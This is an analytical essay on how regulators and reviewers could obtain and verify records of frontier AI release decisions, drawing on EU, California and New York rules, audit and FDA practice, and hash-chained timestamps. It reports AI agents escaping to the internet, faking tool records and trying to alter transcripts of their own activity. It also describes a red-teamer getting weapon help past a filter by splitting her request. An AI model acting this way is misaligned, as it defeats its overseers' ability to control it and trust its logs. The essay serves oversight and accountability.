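The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health or safety, for example. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how a developer can do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but signing is voluntary, and a developer may show by other means that it complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

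A developer that has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice writes a Model Report before it puts a model on the European market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including what safety margins it has allowed. It must list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision.

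OpenAI promises a very similar justification in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but sets no deadline. Under the code, the AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer, but only if it sends an interim report containing the reasons without delay. The full test results can therefore arrive three weeks after the launch, but the reasons must come sooner. This order makes sense given the concern about after-the-fact reasons, because an executive's reasons, unlike most test logs, carry no date of their own.

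The developer must update the report when something materially undermines its justification. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before putting the changed version on the market. Each update has a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why, so the AI Office can see when a reason first appeared.

The code is weaker on the records behind the report. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after launch. They must also "keep track of" the key decisions in their risk assessment, but the ten-year rule probably does not cover this requirement because it comes earlier in the text. Developers do not have to gather this material in one place until the AI Office asks for it, so they could comply by leaving it scattered across employees' emails, as long as those emails are not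 deleted.

Samwald and colleagues wrote that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices the incident, so companies need to track it beforehand. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and keep the documentation for at least five years. The argument for tracking information beforehand also applies to release decisions.

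### Results for the public in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish the most. Before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can include this summary in a system card. They do not have to explain why they thought the results were good enough.

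An earlier draft of the bill came closer to requiring reasons. The July 2025 version would have made developers publish their reasoning for a decision to deploy, the process behind it and the limitations of their assessments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). This applied only "if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk", so a developer could have avoided it by finding that its safeguards had dealt with the risk. Lawmakers later dropped the clause. In September the committee reported that, to meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers had also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

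SB 53 does require a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This resembles what the Supreme Court required of agencies in *Fox*, except for the timing. A developer could relax a rule, launch a model under the relaxed version the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

SB 53's record-keeping duty is narrow. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require developers to keep test logs, drafts or messages that never went into a published document. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep a full copy of their safety protocol, including revisions, while the model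 was available and for five years afterward. It would also have let the attorney general read that copy.

California's ban on false statements comes closest to a rule on after-the-fact reasons. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless it spoke reasonably and in good faith. Suppose the company in the Monday example wrote on Friday, "We released the model because our monitoring was strong." If nobody had thought about monitoring before the launch, that statement could break the law. But if the company wrote only that its monitoring makes the model safe, the statement might be true, so a well-advised company would choose that version. Even if the company chose the first version, the attorney general would need internal records to prove it false, and the company may not have had to keep them.

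New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version, signed in December 2025, required developers to keep their safety protocols and records of any revisions for as long as a model was deployed plus five years, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). In March 2026 the legislature replaced that text with one much closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same list of things to publish as California's law, the same ban on false statements and the same five-year rule for redacted information. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

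New York may eventually require more. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules under the Act, which the responsible agency in California lacks. The department could try to require records of release decisions, though developers would probably object that the Act requires only summaries. The federal government may also challenge both laws, because President Trump has directed agencies to contest state AI laws that interfere with a light national standard.

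Neither California nor New York treats internal use as deployment. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the state keeps it confidential. In California the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state has to agree to it.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

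The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and the first audits may depend heavily on what each company and its auditor agree to examine. An auditor with contractual access to the safety group's minutes could check a release decision far better than any reader of a system card could. An auditor given only a description of the company's controls could confirm that an approval process exists without seeing an approval.

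### What the companies promise

OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* to document more than either state requires, including the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote for SB 53 and the European code, is narrower, and Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the earlier one. The newer framework does not give the advisory group the job of judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI commits in the older framework to working with outside testers, but in the newer one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

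The difference affects which records a regulator can insist on, because SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its published framework. If only the newer document counts as that framework, OpenAI could be fined for failing to document its justification for accepting a model's risks, but not for failing to record the advisory group's reasoning. Critics relied on the older document when they accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, three months before the newer one came out. A similar complaint today would probably begin with an argument about which document applies.

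When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. According to Not For Private Gain, this means they may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. A good argument that a launch was safe would not show that the directors had kept this promise. If they delayed a model because its monitoring was weak and then released it because a competitor was gaining customers, only a record of their reasons would reveal the problem. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to state, in its first annual mission report, when the Safety and Security Committee used its powers and how the company told the committee about incidents.

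Anthropic was more specific about telling its board. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force until February 2026, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and with a trust that elects some of the directors. Anthropic has since begun publishing Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models at a given date. These contain a lot of reasoning, but a report may come out weeks before or after a particular launch.

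In the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind promises to review a safety case before launching a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. An internal governance body decides whether the case is good enough. A well-written safety case contains the argument a reviewer needs, but Google makes no general promise to show it to outsiders.

| Source of the duty or promise | What the developer writes | By when | Are reasons for the release included? | Who normally sees it |
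|---|---|---|---|---|
| European code | Model Report | Market launch, with up to 15 business days more for the full results | Yes, and how the developer decided | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| SB 53 | Transparency report | Before or at deployment | No | Everyone |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Transparency report | Before or at deployment | No | Everyone |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, advisory group's decision | Reports before the group's review | Yes, the group's | Company leaders; the public gets OpenAI's reasoning for major launches |
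| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Justification for accepting the risks | No deadline | Yes | AI Office, through the Model Report |
| Anthropic, policy until February 2026 | Capability report and decision | Before proceeding | Yes | Board and trust |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Safety case | Before launch | Yes | Internal governance body |

### Asking OpenAI for its records

Outsiders have had little success in getting OpenAI's internal records about the Hugging Face breach. On 10 August 2026, 29 members of the House of Representatives sent a letter asking the company to publish its logs and answer 23 questions within two weeks (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Several questions were about the company's decisions. The members asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI beforehand and what it did in response. They also asked for its basis for concluding that it was safe to resume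 training, if it had done so after a pause.

OpenAI answered a week late and did not send the logs. According to Casar, it pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post and reports by outside researchers and other companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described work on systems that could stop a misbehaving model without waiting for a person. Casar called the response insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September.

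OpenAI had some reason not to publish raw logs, which probably contain working attack methods and stolen passwords, but it could have shown them to the members privately. That risk also does not explain why OpenAI, by Casar's account, left out simpler facts such as how many times its models had reached the internet without permission. The members could not force OpenAI to answer, because a letter from individual representatives is only a request.

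The outside researchers saw more, within limits OpenAI set. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an independent evaluator, had six days of supervised access. Casar complained that the investigators could not see everything the models had written and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the agents' first escape and their first use of message boards, both in May. A court could have ordered an agency to fill such a gap, but nobody could order OpenAI to do so.

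Some of the evidence was also damaged. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI wiped the agents' message board as a side effect of rebuilding the server they had crashed in July. The investigators found agents faking records of the tools they had used and trying to alter transcripts of their own activity. Even a log made at the time is poor evidence if the model being tested could edit it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could issue subpoenas, but he says they yielded little. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. The company allegedly supplied some publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts", redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and only general descriptions of selected incidents. If this is accurate, the state received almost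 nothing showing how people inside OpenAI made decisions.

The complaint gives only one side of the dispute, and no court has ruled on it. Companies often object to a broad subpoena and then hand over documents in stages, so a thin first response does not prove that OpenAI was hiding something. Bonta also says that OpenAI, in response to his office's questions, admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

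Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. In a lawsuit, the state can normally demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge settles disputes over what the company must produce. The public may learn more about OpenAI's decisions from this case than from what SB 53 requires the company to publish, but only because a serious incident happened first.

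### What METR saw at Anthropic

Unpublished records can change an outside reviewer's judgment even when nobody is suing. Anthropic concluded in a Risk Report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

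METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR thus agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but largely for a different reason. If an agency had called a product safe because of its safeguards, a judge following *Chenery* could not uphold the finding on the ground that the product was too weak to hurt anyone. The reason matters for AI too, because a safety argument based on limited capability may not hold for the next model.

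Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR material that made Anthropic look worse. It may also have had good reasons to withhold the examples from the public, since some people could have used them to evade its monitoring. But anyone who relied on the published report would have overestimated how well that monitoring worked. A reviewer should be cautious about approving a launch based on public documents alone, even when everything in them is true.

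### What a reviewer could get after the Monday launch

Suppose the developer in the Monday example has signed the European code and earns more than $500 million a year. By Monday the AI Office would have at least the company's interim report, which justified the launch by the low biology score. After the researcher refuted the score on Wednesday, the company would have to update the report within a reasonable time. Its new reason, monitoring, would then appear in the second version, with a date and an explanation of the change. The AI Office could see that the reason was new, though the code does not require it to disregard new reasons.

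The AI Office might also receive a record of the red-teamer's successful attack. Developers must supply all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples from each evaluation, and any run that materially affects their understanding of a risk. Her attack arguably belongs in that last group, but her advice to delay the launch does not. The AI Office could therefore learn that the safeguards had failed without learning that anyone had objected to the launch.

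In California, the attorney general would start with the system card and the Friday blog post, but the red-teamer could be a better source. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they reasonably believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe and report it to the attorney general. It would not protect her if she were a contractor, because lawmakers removed contractors from the bill in 2025.

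An academic or journalist would have only the published documents. The AI Office must treat the reports it receives as confidential, and it publishes nothing about how it uses its powers, according to The Next Web. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, and to order its withdrawal from the European market, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has used any of these powers.

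A model that stays inside the company is even harder to review. A developer does not have to send a Model Report until it puts a model on the market, and it is unclear whether Europe's incident rules cover a model that is never marketed. OpenAI says the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was internal. A reviewer in California or New York would have at most a confidential summary.

Even for the Monday launch, a reviewer could not count on getting a document in which the chief executive gave her own reasons before users got access. The company must describe to the AI Office how it made the decision, but an employee can write that description after the chief executive has decided. None of these rules requires her to sign her reasons, or the company to prove when they were written or keep the objections she heard. The AI Office could ask for her original approval as evidence of a "key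 decision", but the company would have to search its email for it, and might find only an "ok to ship" message with no reasons.

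## The decision file a reviewer would need

If reasons given after the fact will not count, a developer's staff need to know before a launch what to write down and keep. Existing laws require only some of these records. Most of the rest follow from the two court rules, and auditors and drug makers have worked out many of the practical details.

### What goes in the file

Under *Chenery*, the reviewer needs the decision-maker's reasons, with her name and the date. *Overton Park* requires the material she had when she made the decision. The reviewer also has to know which model that material describes and which rules the company was applying.

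| Item | What the reviewer uses it for | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the model tested, and of the one released | Confirming that the tests describe what users got | *Overton Park* |
| Text of the safety framework in force that day | Judging the launch by the rule as it stood, without later amendments | *Chenery* |
| Thresholds, with the date the company set them | Ruling out a threshold that moved after the score came in | *Chenery* |
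| All test results, including bad and abandoned ones | Seeing whether the company ignored evidence against the launch | *Overton Park* |
| Dissents, and the answers to them | Seeing whether anyone with authority considered the objection | *Overton Park* |
| Alternatives considered | Checking that the company thought about a delay or a smaller release | *Chenery* |
| Dated statement of reasons, signed by the person who decided | Telling original reasons from new ones | *Chenery* |
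| Index of what that person saw | Separating what she considered from what the company merely had | *Overton Park* |
| Log of later additions | Stopping an explanation written after launch from passing as an original | Both |

The FDA has to keep a similar file on its own decisions. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the file to contain the basis for the decision and the recommendations of individual employees, and to reveal "significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution". Under an FDA staff manual (2004), when drug reviewers cannot agree, their written views go up the supervisory chain with the decision package. A developer should do the same, so that dissents reach the chief executive while they can still affect the decision.

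In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a running record that links each model version and its evaluations to the approvals and waivers it received, with the reasons for them. They observe that organizations now often scatter this information across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They also wrote a free software library that logs these events while engineers work. Such software could collect much of the file automatically, but someone would still have to supply the reasons.

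### How auditors do it

Investors rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the work behind it, much as the public relies on a system card. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its standard *AS 1215* covers what they must write down.

An audit file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, found and concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when they did so. The team need not explain the basics of either auditing or the client's industry, which this reader is expected to have studied. The AI equivalent would be an experienced evaluator from another organization who can work out from the file alone why the company released the model. A developer could test whether its files meet this standard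 by giving an old one to an employee from a different team.

Auditors must keep information that contradicts their conclusions. A team member who still disagrees at the end should record the disagreement in the file. The team also writes a completion document that lists every significant finding and cites the supporting papers. This document is a good model for the decision file's index.

Auditors have to finish their work and reviews before they release the report. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file. The PCAOB cut this from 45 days in a change announced in the Federal Register (2024) and phased in by firm size. After that, auditors may not delete anything for seven years. They may add documents, but each must show when it was added, who prepared it and why it was added. For a model launch, the 14 days would start when users get access. The chief executive would have signed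 her reasons before then, and the developer could use the 14 days to collect test logs.

If it later appears that auditors skipped a step, the PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires them to show with "persuasive other evidence" that they did the work. An oral explanation alone is not enough, though it can clarify written evidence. The board explains in an appendix that it first proposed a stricter rule from California, which presumes that undocumented work was not done unless the auditor proves otherwise. Critics objected that courts might treat this as a rule of evidence, and that nobody could rebut the presumption if oral explanations did not count. The board dropped the presumption but kept the requirement for other evidence.

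This is a sensible way to treat gaps in a developer's file. Colleagues' memories of a conversation about monitoring would not be enough to fill one, but a calendar entry and a chat message from the week before launch might be. The board also warned that a signed-off checklist is generally not sufficient proof of work by itself. If a safety group ticks a box marked "biology", the tick is little evidence that it did the work.

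The standard has not stopped some auditors from improperly altering their files. According to the PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight*, the board has issued 61 disciplinary orders over failures to cooperate with its inspections and investigations, and most involved improperly altered documents. It barred 45 people from the profession in those cases. Developers may be more tempted than auditors to alter their files, because the files concern their own product. But the orders show that inspectors who ask for files can catch people changing them.

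### Recording tests as they happen

Drug makers have less freedom than auditors over when they record their work. US rules require them to document production and laboratory work "at the time of performance". The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains what this means in practice. A technician may not write a result on scrap paper, copy it into the official notebook and throw the scrap away. Software should save data after each step rather than at the end of a batch, and log who changed what and when. Staff may not make changes through a shared login, and anyone who can alter files should be independent of those responsible for the results.

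The FDA forbids "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the product passes. A laboratory can reject a result only with a documented scientific reason. Even then, the people who decide whether to release the batch get the rejected result and the investigation that explains it.

This rule would be especially useful for AI, because a developer can easily rerun an evaluation with a different prompt or grading method and report whichever score falls below the threshold. The FDA recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages, so that a missing page is easy to notice. An evaluation team could get the same protection from software that numbers each run when it starts. Staff need to write an explanation only when they discard a run of a test that has a threshold. Red-teamers improvise, so they should not have to justify every abandoned conversation.

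The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Written procedures; deviations* also requires drug makers to record and justify any departure from their written procedures. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that skipped a step in its framework would have to record the omission and the reason for it before anyone complained.

Unlike a drug, an AI model can try to alter its own test records. OpenAI's agents tried to alter transcripts of their own activity, so the logs should go to a system that the model under test cannot write to.

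### The Monday launch with a proper file

Suppose the developer in the Monday example had kept a decision file. Its model is called Larch, and users get access at 09:00 on Monday 8 June. The file's index reads as follows:

| Item | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday 12 May | Threshold of 50% on a test of laboratory protocols, with two biologists' reasons for choosing it |
| 2 | Monday 25 May | Identifier of the version under test, build 417, and the text of the safety framework |
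| 3 | Wednesday 27 May | First run of the test: 53% |
| 4 | Thursday 28 May | Note that the grader had wrongly given marks for unfinished answers; second run with a stricter grader: 41% |
| 5 | Friday 5 June | The red-teamer's message: she got help with a weapon by splitting up her request, and wants a week's delay |
| 6 | Saturday 6 June | New filter that reads whole conversations; 3 of her next 40 attempts succeed; two biologists assess those answers; she still wants the delay |
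| 7 | Sunday 7 June, 14:00 | Safety group's recommendation to release, with a note on releasing only to vetted customers |
| 8 | Sunday 7 June, 18:10 | Chief executive's statement of reasons |

The statement takes up less than a page:

> I approve general access to Larch, build 417 with Saturday's filter, from 09:00 tomorrow. My main reason is that the model scored 41% on biology, and our framework requires extra safeguards at 50%. The first run scored above 50%. The test team attributes that to a grading error, and I am relying on them without having checked. Our red-teamer wants another week. I disagree, because the filter stopped 37 of her 40 new attempts and our biologists think the other three answers would not help a novice. I considered limiting access to vetted customers, but with a score this low, I don't think the extra protection justifies excluding everyone else. If a corrected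 score reaches 50%, I will limit access until we have decided again. I read items 1 and 3 to 7, but not the raw test logs.

On Wednesday 10 June, the outside researcher shows that a setting in the company's software had cut off Larch's longer answers, and that the model scores 58% with the setting corrected. The reviewer can see from item 4 that staff noticed many unfinished answers and never asked why. That is a mistake in the decision itself, and the reviewer can find it without relying on the researcher's new results. Item 3 also makes deliberate concealment less likely, since the company kept the high score and showed it to the chief executive.

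On Friday 12 June the company publishes a blog post with three claims about the launch.

The file supports the company's claim that "We knew that a tester had got past our safeguards, and we added a filter before launch that stopped most of her later attempts." Items 5 and 6 record the attack, the filter and the 40 attempts, and the chief executive mentioned them in her statement. If the company had written that it "fixed" the problem, the reviewer would point to the three attempts that succeeded.

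**"The answers that got through were harmless because they left out the quantities and the order of the steps."** This is an elaboration because it explains more fully the view the chief executive had relied on, which was the biologists' view that the answers would not help a novice. The reviewer can give it weight after checking it against the three answers in item 6. If those answers do include quantities, the explanation is wrong, even though it did not come too late.

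**"Our monitoring would have caught any misuse."** This reason is new, since the chief executive did not mention monitoring and read no documents about it. If engineers wrote a glowing report on the monitoring system in April, the company may add it to the file on Friday, with the date, a name and a reason. But the report would show only that the system existed before the launch, not that she relied on it.

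Her statement also makes it harder to defend the launch with Friday's argument. She had written that she would limit access if a corrected score reached 50%, so the company has to explain why it is leaving the model fully available and record that choice as a new decision.

### Proving the date without publishing the file

The decision file is reliable only if its dates are genuine. Between November 2016 and May 2018, auditors at Deloitte in Ontario changed their computer clocks to get around controls in the firm's software. They backdated their sign-offs on more than 930 working papers, according to CPA Ontario (2023), the province's accounting regulator. An AI developer also controls its own clocks, so someone outside the company has to vouch for the date of each document, though that person doesn't need to see the document itself.

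The company can use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a file from its hash alone or make a second file with the same hash.

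The company would date the Larch statement like this:

1. The chief executive signs it at 18:10 on Sunday. The company's software adds a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could guess the wording of a short memo and confirm the guess by hashing it.
2. The software calculates the hash and sends only that to an outside timestamping service.
3. The service adds the time, 18:12, puts its digital signature on the hash and the time together, and sends this back as a receipt.
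4. The company stores the receipt with the exact file that the chief executive signed.
5. Weeks later, the reviewer gets both, hashes the file, compares the result with the hash in the receipt and checks the service's signature.

If the two hashes match, the statement existed by 18:12 on Sunday and not even a comma has changed since. The idea is well established, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked timestamps to the researchers Haber and Stornetta. *Mandato* (2026) notes that European law presumes the integrity of records sealed by an approved provider.

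A hash cannot show that the statement is true, that the chief executive wrote it, read it or meant it, or that the company put every relevant document in the file. The receipt shows only the latest date on which the company could have written the statement, so the company could have written it in April, before it ran any tests. It can rule this out by including in the statement the hash of each document listed in the index, because nobody could have known the hash of Saturday's test results before Saturday.

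A dishonest company could also prepare rival memos. On Sunday it could write one statement that relies on the biology score and another that relies on monitoring, get a receipt for each, and later produce whichever has survived criticism. The way to prevent this is to make the company enter everything in a single running log, where each entry depends on the one before:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ dₙ)*

Here *dₙ* is the hash of the newest document, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous entry, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is the hash function. If the company later removes or alters entry 8, entry 9 and everything after it will no longer match the copies held outside. Two statements from Sunday would appear as two entries. The reviewer could ask for the document behind each one, and could draw an adverse inference if the company said it had lost one.

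The company must not run this log alone. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator keeps its own log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. The operator could, for instance, keep two logs and show only one. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for outside services that keep such logs. These services must not delete or reorder entries or show different people different versions, and anyone with access can list everything a given company has registered. They can accept a hash in place of a sensitive document. The standard was written for software suppliers, but its methods would work for release decisions too.

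A company could still register its second memo with a different service or under a different name, so the reviewer should announce in advance which log counts and ignore receipts from anywhere else. Birkholz and colleagues also accept that a public log does not stop a dishonest company from registering false statements. The log also cannot force the company to register the red-teamer's message. But a company that wanted to hide the message would have to leave it out of the log before the launch, when it did not yet know which documents would matter.

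### When a model writes the memo

A written reason used to be some evidence of thought, because a person had to write it. Larch itself could now write the chief executive's statement in seconds, along with an equally persuasive one for delaying the launch. She could sign the first without reading it, and the timestamp would still be valid.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that safety documents are ceasing to reflect what people understand. They warn that after-the-fact reasons and over-polished safety cases can be highly coherent, so a reviewer should not take good prose as a sign of good thinking. They propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement of what she understands. For each part of the safety argument, she records whether she can explain and defend it herself or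 is trusting someone else, and why that trust is justified. She also lists what she does not understand and whether her decision depends on it.

The Larch statement does some of this. The chief executive admitted that she had not checked the explanation for the first score, but her decision depended almost entirely on that explanation. Under the proposal, she would have had to resolve the question, give good grounds for trusting the test team, or postpone the decision. Any of these might have led somebody to ask about the unfinished answers.

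A model could also write the personal statement, so Barrett and colleagues suggest tests that a person has to take: defending the safety argument without automated help, predicting what would follow if one piece of evidence failed, and finding the flaw in a plausible but wrong argument written by AI. They applied their method to a fictional robotics company and to a book's argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They did not give the tests to any decision-makers, so it is unclear how well the tests work.

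Even so, a short version would be worth trying. Before a major launch, a member of the board's safety committee could question the chief executive for fifteen minutes and put the recording in the file. "What if the 41% is wrong?" would have been a good opening question. The courts' reluctance to question officials who gave written reasons makes less sense when a model may have written those reasons, so a reviewer should be willing to question a developer who has given written reasons.

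The company should also keep the prompts and drafts of the statement, since they can help show whether the chief executive thought about the decision. If an assistant asked the model for "the strongest case for launching on Monday", the result is an advocate's brief. If the chief executive asked for the arguments on both sides, crossed out two and added a doubt of her own, the edits are decent evidence that she thought about it. Banning AI from the whole file would be a mistake, since models are good at summarizing thousands of pages of logs, but the chief executive can write the one-page statement herself.

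None of this proves that she relied on the reasons she understood, so the reviewer still has to look for the usual signs that a record was made to fit a decision.

### Cost, secrets and small updates

When auditors complained that the PCAOB's standard would make them write down every conversation and passing thought, the board replied that they need not record each conversation or interim conclusion. It also let them leave out information that at first seemed to contradict their findings, if they later found it to be wrong or incomplete. A developer should adopt the first allowance but keep the contradictory information. The FDA's rule that laboratories keep rejected results is safer, because a developer can be wrong about which results to dismiss. The Larch team thought it had explained away the 53% score, which turned out to be closer to the truth.

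For a major launch, most of the file is tests and reports that the company needs anyway. The statement and index might take the chief executive an hour or two, and hashing takes almost no time. Searching staff chat for warnings like the red-teamer's will probably take the most work, but it is also the step most likely to turn up something the company needs to know.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than they seem. The reviewer needs to know that build 417 is the model users received, and a hash of its weights can establish this without revealing them. The company can put attack methods that work in a restricted part of the file, for the reviewer to read on the company's premises. Competitors might still infer from a burst of new log entries that a launch was near, so only reviewers should have access to the log.

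Legal privilege is a harder problem. American law generally lets clients withhold confidential legal advice, so a developer might copy its lawyers on every safety memo and then claim that the whole file is privileged. Drug companies have tried something similar. In its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements*, the FDA answers that a firm cannot prove it followed the rules with records the agency may not see. A firm also cannot withhold a required record just because a lawyer produced it, but it may black out anything the agency has no right to read.

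A reviewer could apply the same principle, that a company may withhold a document but then cannot rely on it. The company should put advice about its legal liability in a separate memo and keep its reasons for thinking the model safe in the file. If the advice is the reason, as when a lawyer supposedly says that a model can skip a safety review, the company has to show the advice or give up the reason. A company that shows legal advice to an outsider may lose the right to withhold it from people who sue later. The red-teamer's warning could also help those people, but it was never legal advice, so a court could probably order the company to hand it over whether or not it was in the file.

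Small updates need much less paperwork. Under AS 1215, auditors write more where the risk is higher and the work takes more judgment. For a minor change to Larch, one page would be enough: the new version, what changed, why the old tests still apply, and who approved it. But twenty minor changes can add up to a different model. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a margin for later improvements, such as a year of better prompting and tools, or further training with about 10% of the original computing power. The company should record in each one-page file how much of the margin it has used. When none is left, the next update needs a full file, even if the change is small.
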